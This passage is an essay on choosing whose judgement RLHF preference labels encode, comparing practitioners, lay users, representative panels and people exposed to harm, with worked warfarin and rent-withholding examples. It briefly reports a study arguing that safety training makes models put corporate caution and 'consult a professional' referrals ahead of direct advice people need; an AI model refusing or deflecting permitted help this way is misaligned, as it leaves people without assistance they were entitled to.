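A company could also use disagreement among lay raters to decide which pairs practitioners should see. Suppose it has $10,000, and a label costs $20 from a practitioner and $1 from a lay rater. It could spend the whole budget on 500 practitioner labels. Or it could buy 5,000 lay labels, five for each of 1,000 pairs, and spend the other $5,000 on 250 practitioner labels for pairs on which the lay raters split three to two.

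To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that practitioners are always right and that the 1,000 pairs are of three kinds. The last two columns are averages.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Chance that each lay rater is right | Wrong majority labels | Wrong labels from a 3–2 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| Unclear | 300 | 60% | 95 | 69 |
| Hidden catch, such as a drug interaction | 100 | 10% | 99 | 7 |

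The lay raters would split three to two on about 230 pairs, few enough that the company could afford to have a practitioner check them all. That would cut the number of wrong labels from about 200 to 118. But 92 of those 118 would be on pairs with a hidden catch, because the lay raters would mostly agree on the wrong answer and those pairs would never go to a practitioner.

| | 500 practitioner labels | Lay labels, with practitioners on 3–2 splits |
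|---|---|---|
| Pairs labelled | 500 | 1,000 |
| Correct labels | 500 | 882 |
| Correct labels on pairs with a hidden catch | 50 of 50 | 8 of 100 |

The mixed approach produces many more correct labels and might well train a better model for everyday questions, but it would train the model to prefer the dangerous answer to questions about drug interactions.

The company can find this problem by having practitioners check a random sample of the pairs on which lay raters mostly agreed. Suppose it uses 150 practitioner labels on split pairs and 100 on a random sample of the other 770. The sample would reveal about 15 wrong labels, 12 of them on pairs with a hidden catch. The total number of wrong labels would rise slightly, to about 131, because practitioners would no longer check every split pair. But the company would know that roughly 15% of the labels it had trusted were wrong. If most of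 the mistakes were about medicines, it could then send medicine questions to pharmacists.

A small random sample can still miss a rare but dangerous mistake. If lay raters shared a mistake on 1% of the pairs they mostly agreed about, a random check of 100 of those pairs would miss every case 37% of the time. Where a mistake could seriously hurt someone, the company should check more pairs on that topic, however well the lay raters agree. Practitioners also make mistakes and disagree, so some of these pairs would need a second practitioner.

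### Separate scores for accuracy and clarity

Coyne recommends that companies ask raters to judge each quality separately, and choose the raters, instructions and method of combining labels to suit each one. He considers a majority vote defensible for facts. For a community's standards, he would keep the percentage on each side, because the company also wants to know how opinion is divided.

A company with a medical chatbot could ask practitioners which of two answers is more accurate and patients which is clearer. It would fit a reward model to each set of labels and combine the scores:

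r = w × r_accuracy + (1 − w) × r_clarity

Suppose the practitioners' scores in the warfarin example measured accuracy and the lay raters' scores measured clarity. Answer A would then be 1.39 points behind on accuracy and 0.62 ahead on clarity. With equal weights, B would win by 0.39 points, and A would win only if w, the weight on accuracy, were below about 0.31. Someone at the company has to choose w and can be asked to defend it. When a company pools its labels instead, each group's weight depends on how many labels the company happened to buy from it.

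Raters who often contradict one another produce small gaps between scores, so a more consistent group will have more influence on the weighted sum than w suggests. An answer with a dangerous mistake can also still score well if it is very clear. To prevent that, the company could set a minimum accuracy score and use clarity only to choose among answers that reach it. But a reward score only ranks answers, so practitioners would first have to mark some as acceptable or unacceptable to show where the minimum should be.

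Accuracy and clarity can also conflict. Patients may find an answer clear because it leaves out a complication, and in Afolabi and colleagues' study, lay people tended to find ChatGPT's more accurate replies harder to understand. Coyne argues on philosophical grounds for separate scores but does not test them.

### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) go further and train a system to predict how each individual rater in a dataset would label a new item. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women. The system draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted scores within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

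The researchers tested a model that predicts how each individual juror would rate a comment, using 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed their own juries. These had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default, and they changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The researchers didn't establish that the new verdicts were better, and there may be no neutral way to do so for a question like toxicity.

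The same idea could work for preference labels. In the warfarin example, each lay rater chose A with probability 0.65 and each practitioner with probability 0.20. If the system averaged those probabilities over a jury of 12, A would win with three practitioners on the jury, tie with four and lose with five. The developer could also change the jury by topic, using mostly pharmacists for a question about medicines and mostly patients for one about tone.

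A company can do this only if it has enough raters in each group to fill the seats and has recorded who they are, which it can do with a short survey. The predictions can also be wrong. Gordon and colleagues explain that taking the median protects against errors in predicting a few jurors, but less well against errors that affect most of them. If the training data contained no pairs about warfarin, the system might wrongly predict that every pharmacist would choose A, and adding pharmacists to the jury wouldn't help.

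*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared jury learning with a newer model that uses raters' demographic details and has specialised components, the "experts" of the title. The newer model predicted raters' judgements about as well on politeness and toxicity and clearly better on a safety dataset where raters often disagreed, and it trained in about half the time. Gordon and colleagues suggest that jury learning could help when doctors disagree about a scan, but neither study tested it with practitioners or used it to train a chatbot.

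## Whose judgement should training encode?

A company that combines separate scores for accuracy and clarity has to choose how much weight to give each, and one that trains with a jury has to choose who sits on it. Statistics can't settle either choice when the groups want different things. Philosophers and AI researchers have given reasons for favouring practitioners, users, a representative public, or the people most exposed to harm, though few would give one group the final say on every question.

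### Practitioners and the standards of a role

The case for practitioners starts from the idea that a good reply depends on the kind of conversation. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) compares scientific, democratic and creative discussion. A scientist needs evidence for a claim, a citizen in a public debate owes others civility, and a storyteller may make things up. Even within science, a school textbook can simplify for its readers in ways a journal article can't. By extension, a chatbot that gives medical advice should meet the standards of medical advice, and clinicians know those standards best.

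Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that raters in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they would like for themselves. Their labels are therefore evidence about a standard, and a company should want raters who know that standard. A pharmacist comparing two answers about ibuprofen, for example, should choose the one that better meets the standard, even if she would enjoy reading the other more.

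Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect people to dispute what good conversation requires, and call for public participation in settling it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its norms. Neither paper concludes that practitioners should set the standard. A lawyer can know the profession's rules thoroughly without the authority to decide whether a chatbot should follow them.

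Those rules also vary between places and sometimes conflict. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tests 12 language models on professional norms in medicine, law, finance and national security. It uses professional codes as its reference but doesn't treat them as moral truth. For each norm, the researchers identify the default rule, whom it is meant to benefit and, where the codes say so, when a professional may depart from it. A company could ask practitioners for the same details with every criterion they write.

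Even experts' judgements of fact can involve values. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite the philosopher Heather Douglas on how much evidence scientists should demand before they call a chemical toxic. A high threshold protects producers from false alarms but exposes consumers to more harm. A pharmacist makes a similar choice when deciding how firmly to warn against combining two drugs whose interaction is rare or uncertain. Training in pharmacology helps the pharmacist estimate the risk, but it doesn't determine how much pain a patient should accept to avoid it.

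### Who benefits from "consult a professional"?

Practitioners may benefit from what the chatbot recommends. A lawyer who rewards it for saying "consult a lawyer" is sending work to the profession. The lawyers in Cheong and colleagues' workshops thought a chatbot should not advise on a client's own situation, and under Reese and colleagues' questions about psychosis, an answer scores lower if it doesn't suggest professional help. Such judgements could come from self-interest, fear of blame, or having seen what happens to people who act without advice. Researchers do not appear to have separated these reasons.

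Hiding who wrote an answer stops a physician from marking it down because an AI wrote it, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest over referrals, because the referral is in the text. A company could instead compare labels from practitioners who gain from new clients, such as fee-charging solicitors, with labels from those who don't, such as salaried legal aid lawyers. It could also show them two versions of an answer, one that says "consult a professional" and one that names a free service, explains what it could do and says how soon to call. If practitioners rewarded both equally, they would be rewarding the referral itself rather than its usefulness to the client.

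AI companies have a similar interest in referrals, which may protect them from blame. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), which compares models' replies with the norms of an online advice community, argues that safety training puts corporate caution ahead of the direct advice people may need to escape harm. If the company and its practitioners both prefer referrals, clients who can't afford a professional lose out, and they may not be among the raters.

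A practitioner with no financial interest can still be paternalistic and, for a client's own good, override what the client wants. A doctor who left out a reasonable treatment for fear that the patient would choose it would be making the decision for the patient. But the dietitian who wanted to keep "glycemic index" out of a reply may only have wanted the client to understand the reply. *ContextAdapt* distinguishes the client's right to decide from the professional's independence from clients and employers. A criterion that rewards "respect for autonomy" could mean either.

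Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that recognises hard choices, helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. That suits a cancer patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one, but the man on warfarin needs a warning rather than a neutral list of options. The objection from paternalism is therefore strongest when the practitioner's knowledge doesn't settle which option is best.

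### Users and advice they can't check

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that developers should train and test models on end users' preferences when those users need to agree with the results. Their examples are detecting toxic language and picking out the main points for a summary. A summary that leaves out what its readers wanted to know isn't useful to them, even if an expert approves of it.

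They also warn that raters can agree closely on a standard that users wouldn't recognise. In one study of television violence, researchers defined their categories so carefully that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same one as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, though few viewers would have put them together. Clinicians could likewise apply a detailed rubric consistently and still miss what patients mean by a helpful answer.

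The same argument doesn't fully cover advice, because having to live with the consequences doesn't help users foresee them. The man on warfarin has far more at stake than the pharmacist, but he can't tell that answer A leaves out the bleeding risk. Kraus and Kroll themselves distinguish tasks with a single observable answer, where disagreement is noise, from tasks that depend on people's beliefs and experiences, and advice often combines the two.

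Users who can't check a recommendation may judge the reasoning instead. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants favoured an AI adviser that reasoned from their preferred values, even when it recommended an option those values did not favour. If preference labels followed the same pattern, training could reward a model for presenting almost any recommendation in the user's own moral language. The participants were more cautious about letting an adviser act for them, and more of them opted out as the proposed tasks gave the AI more autonomy.

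One remedy is to collect what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more. A pharmacist could note that answer A omits the bleeding risk before patients compare it with B. If many patients still disliked B, the company would learn that a correct answer also needs some warmth. The pharmacist would still influence the labels by choosing what to note, and patients who read the notes might overestimate how clear the answer was without them.

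A model also affects people other than its users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. Most say yes, but copyright holders would be harmed, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. Users' claim to decide is strongest when a reply affects only them.

### A representative public

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that technical work alone can't limit the dangers of AI. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), summarise their view as being that too narrow a section of society shapes AI safety for the results to be legitimate. On this argument, people who have to live with a powerful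 technology should have a say in how it behaves, even if they know less than practitioners such as pharmacists. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) defines democratic decisions as ones in which participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage, which companies don't provide by hiring whoever signs up to a labelling platform.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to come closer by copying the lottery that selects members of a citizens' assembly. They used PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographic details, and drew a panel of 145 raters to match US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They then trained models with DPO to minimise

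panel loss = (1/145) × the sum, over panel members, of each member's average loss

Because the formula averages each panel member's comparisons first, someone who labelled 100 pairs has no more influence than someone who labelled ten. A second version kept every rater but weighted each by their chance of being drawn for the panel.

The researchers compared the models against 75 principles an earlier project had collected from a representative panel of Americans. The model trained on the 145 raters ranked first under all six methods of combining the rankings, and the weighted version beat ordinary training on everyone's labels. This shows that raters who resemble the US public can move a model towards principles the US public chose, but not that the model gives better advice. The raters matched Americans' demographics but not necessarily their opinions, since some lived in other countries.

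A panel of 145 would usually contain no pharmacist. A group that makes up 2% of the population would get about three seats, so the majority could still outvote it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), another analysis of PRISM, argues that combining conflicting preferences in one reward model treats some users unfairly. It recommends wider public participation and models that adapt to individual users.

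Raters can also choose only from the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies written to reflect different values. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, the values in their replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. Their replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression. A grieving person may want a reply that draws on their faith, but their label can't show this if every reply on offer is secular.

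When the team generated four replies independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four replies with diverse values raised the share to 60%. The team used this method for Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Subsets with 2,215 of the annotators are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, although Zhang, Milli and colleagues avoid calling them representative.

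Practitioners face the same limit. If both answers about ibuprofen omit the bleeding risk, a pharmacist can't ask for it by choosing one of them.

The public could instead express its views through written principles, without labelling answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) favours training on such principles because people can read and debate them, which they can't easily do with thousands of crowdworkers' choices. It describes an Anthropic project in which a model trained on principles from the public performed at least as well as one trained on the company's own. Under such a system, the public could decide whether a chatbot may apply the law to someone's own case, and lawyers could check whether it gets the law right.

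### People most exposed to harm

Equal votes can also be unfair to people who have more to lose. If most raters don't notice an insult to a minority, a model trained on their labels may repeat it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the raters a harm would affect most directly. They argue that this could be fairer, and that people who suffer a harm tend to know more about its effects. They even consider giving all the weight to the person who objects most when raters disagree strongly.

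Some evidence supports the argument from knowledge. The community experts in Chicago recognised threats that social work students missed, and consumers reported more bias in medical answers than physicians or equity experts did. But people learn most readily about harms they can recognise, and the warfarin interaction is not one of these. Giving all the weight to the strongest objection would also let one careless or unusually sensitive rater decide the result.

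In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) draw on standpoint theory, which holds that people's social position affects what they notice and know. They asked 30 crowdworkers to rate the fairness of a job advertisement for a secretary and a skincare advertisement. The workers then highlighted passages, tagged them with the parts of their identity that had influenced their judgement, and explained why. One worker had called the job advertisement "very fair", but on reflection noticed that requiring native English speakers could exclude perfectly fluent bilingual people.

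Workers from the same group could react differently. Two women read the skincare advertisement's promise of "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One said it made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, and the other thought it told her she wasn't pretty enough. They differed in ethnicity and in how they felt about their looks, so recording only their gender would have explained little. Arzberger and colleagues argue for recording how a rater's position influenced each judgement, which doesn't require giving any rater extra weight.

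This kind of labelling is slow and can be distressing. The workers took an average of 32 minutes to label two texts, or about £2.40 per text at £9 an hour, and some found it painful to revisit childhood memories. A company that relied on this labelling would be giving the hardest work to the people it was trying to protect. Advocacy groups could supply some of the same knowledge, but their precise role in AI development is still an open question, according to a workshop summary from Stanford Ethics in Society.

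### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues tested whether the choice of group changes a model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, and each rated five replies to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. The replies came from a small model without safety filtering, so some were offensive. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the five-point scale.

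The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

| Raters compared | Quality measured | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The differences were three to five percentage points, and were statistically significant when the researchers pooled the results from all seven models. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies and agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its scores may fit some groups' idea of emotional awareness better than others'. It gave lower scores to a model trained on Black participants' ratings, though Black users might not find that model less emotionally aware. The researchers would have needed each group to rate the finished models to find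 out.

How the researchers handled disagreement among raters mattered more than whether the raters were men or women. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, training on the average rating for each reply reduced it by 0.229, and training on the majority vote reduced it by 0.158. Training only on unanimous ratings reduced it by 0.039, but raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 replies, so that model had only about 260 to learn from.

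Ali and colleagues ask how training should balance experts and users, and conclude that expert knowledge should serve democratic inclusion rather than replace it. Their experiment can't support that conclusion, because they recruited raters by demographics, not expertise. Whether a reply is toxic also depends partly on who reads it, unlike the effect of ibuprofen on someone taking warfarin. Raters disagreed within every group, with Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranging from 0.33 to 0.44.

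Repeating the study with pharmacists and patients instead of demographic groups would come closer to the missing comparison between practitioners' and lay raters' labels.

### Should a tenant withhold her rent?

Suppose a tenant's heating has been broken for six weeks and her landlord ignores her messages. She asks a chatbot whether she should stop paying rent.

Part of the answer to a question about withholding rent is a matter of law. Many US states let tenants withhold rent over serious disrepair if they follow certain steps, such as giving written notice. In England, a tenant who stops paying risks eviction for arrears. Housing lawyers should label this part, and if two of them disagree about a notice period, the company should check the statute instead of averaging their answers.

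Another part calls for a professional standard. A competent adviser would ask where she lives and whether she has reported the fault in writing, and would warn her about eviction before discussing how to put pressure on the landlord. *ContextAdapt* offers a useful test, in which a model should respond differently when the professional norm changes but not when irrelevant details do. The reply should change if the tenant lived in New York instead of London, but the legal advice should stay the same if she only wrote more angrily.

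Housing advisers are well placed to write these criteria, but they shouldn't settle all of them alone. Whether a chatbot may apply the law to a tenant's case affects tenants' access to help and lawyers' income, so the public should have a say. Landlords, for instance, could reasonably object to a chatbot that encouraged tenants to break the law. Tenants who have been evicted might add practical warnings, such as how hard it was to find another home.

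What remains depends on the tenant's own values. Suppose withholding rent would raise the chance of getting the heating repaired this winter from 30% to 60%, but carry a 10% chance that she loses her home. If we ignore other costs, withholding is worth the risk when

0.30 × (how bad a winter without heating would be) > 0.10 × (how bad losing her home would be)

In other words, withholding rent makes sense only if losing her home would be less than three times as bad for the tenant as a winter without heating. A housing lawyer might estimate the probabilities, though rarely this precisely. But the lawyer can't say how much worse eviction would be for her than the cold. A tenant who plans to move in the spring might consider eviction twice as bad. Another, whose child has just settled at the local school, might consider it twenty times as bad. Given the same law and the same odds, the first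 should withhold rent and the second should keep paying.

A rater who labels "withhold your rent" as the better answer to a tenant adds their own weighing of the outcomes to the training data. That is a mistake whether the rater is a lawyer, a crowdworker or another tenant. Raters should instead favor replies that explain the risks, ask the tenant what matters most to her and help her act on her decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly separate learning how to assist people from learning what a particular user wants.

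| Part of the reply | Who should judge it | What the label should reward |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she may withhold rent, and how | Housing lawyers | Correct law for the place where she lives |
| What to ask and warn her about | Housing advisers, with tenants' input | Asking about written notice, warning of eviction |
| Whether to advise on her own case | The public, advised by lawyers and tenants | Following the agreed rule |
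| Whether the reply is clear | Tenants | Next steps that she can understand |
| Whether the risk is worth taking | The tenant herself, in the conversation | Leaving the decision to her |

Her values aren't the only consideration if other people share the risk. If she and her flatmates signed one tenancy agreement, they could lose their home too, and she should learn that from the reply before she decides.
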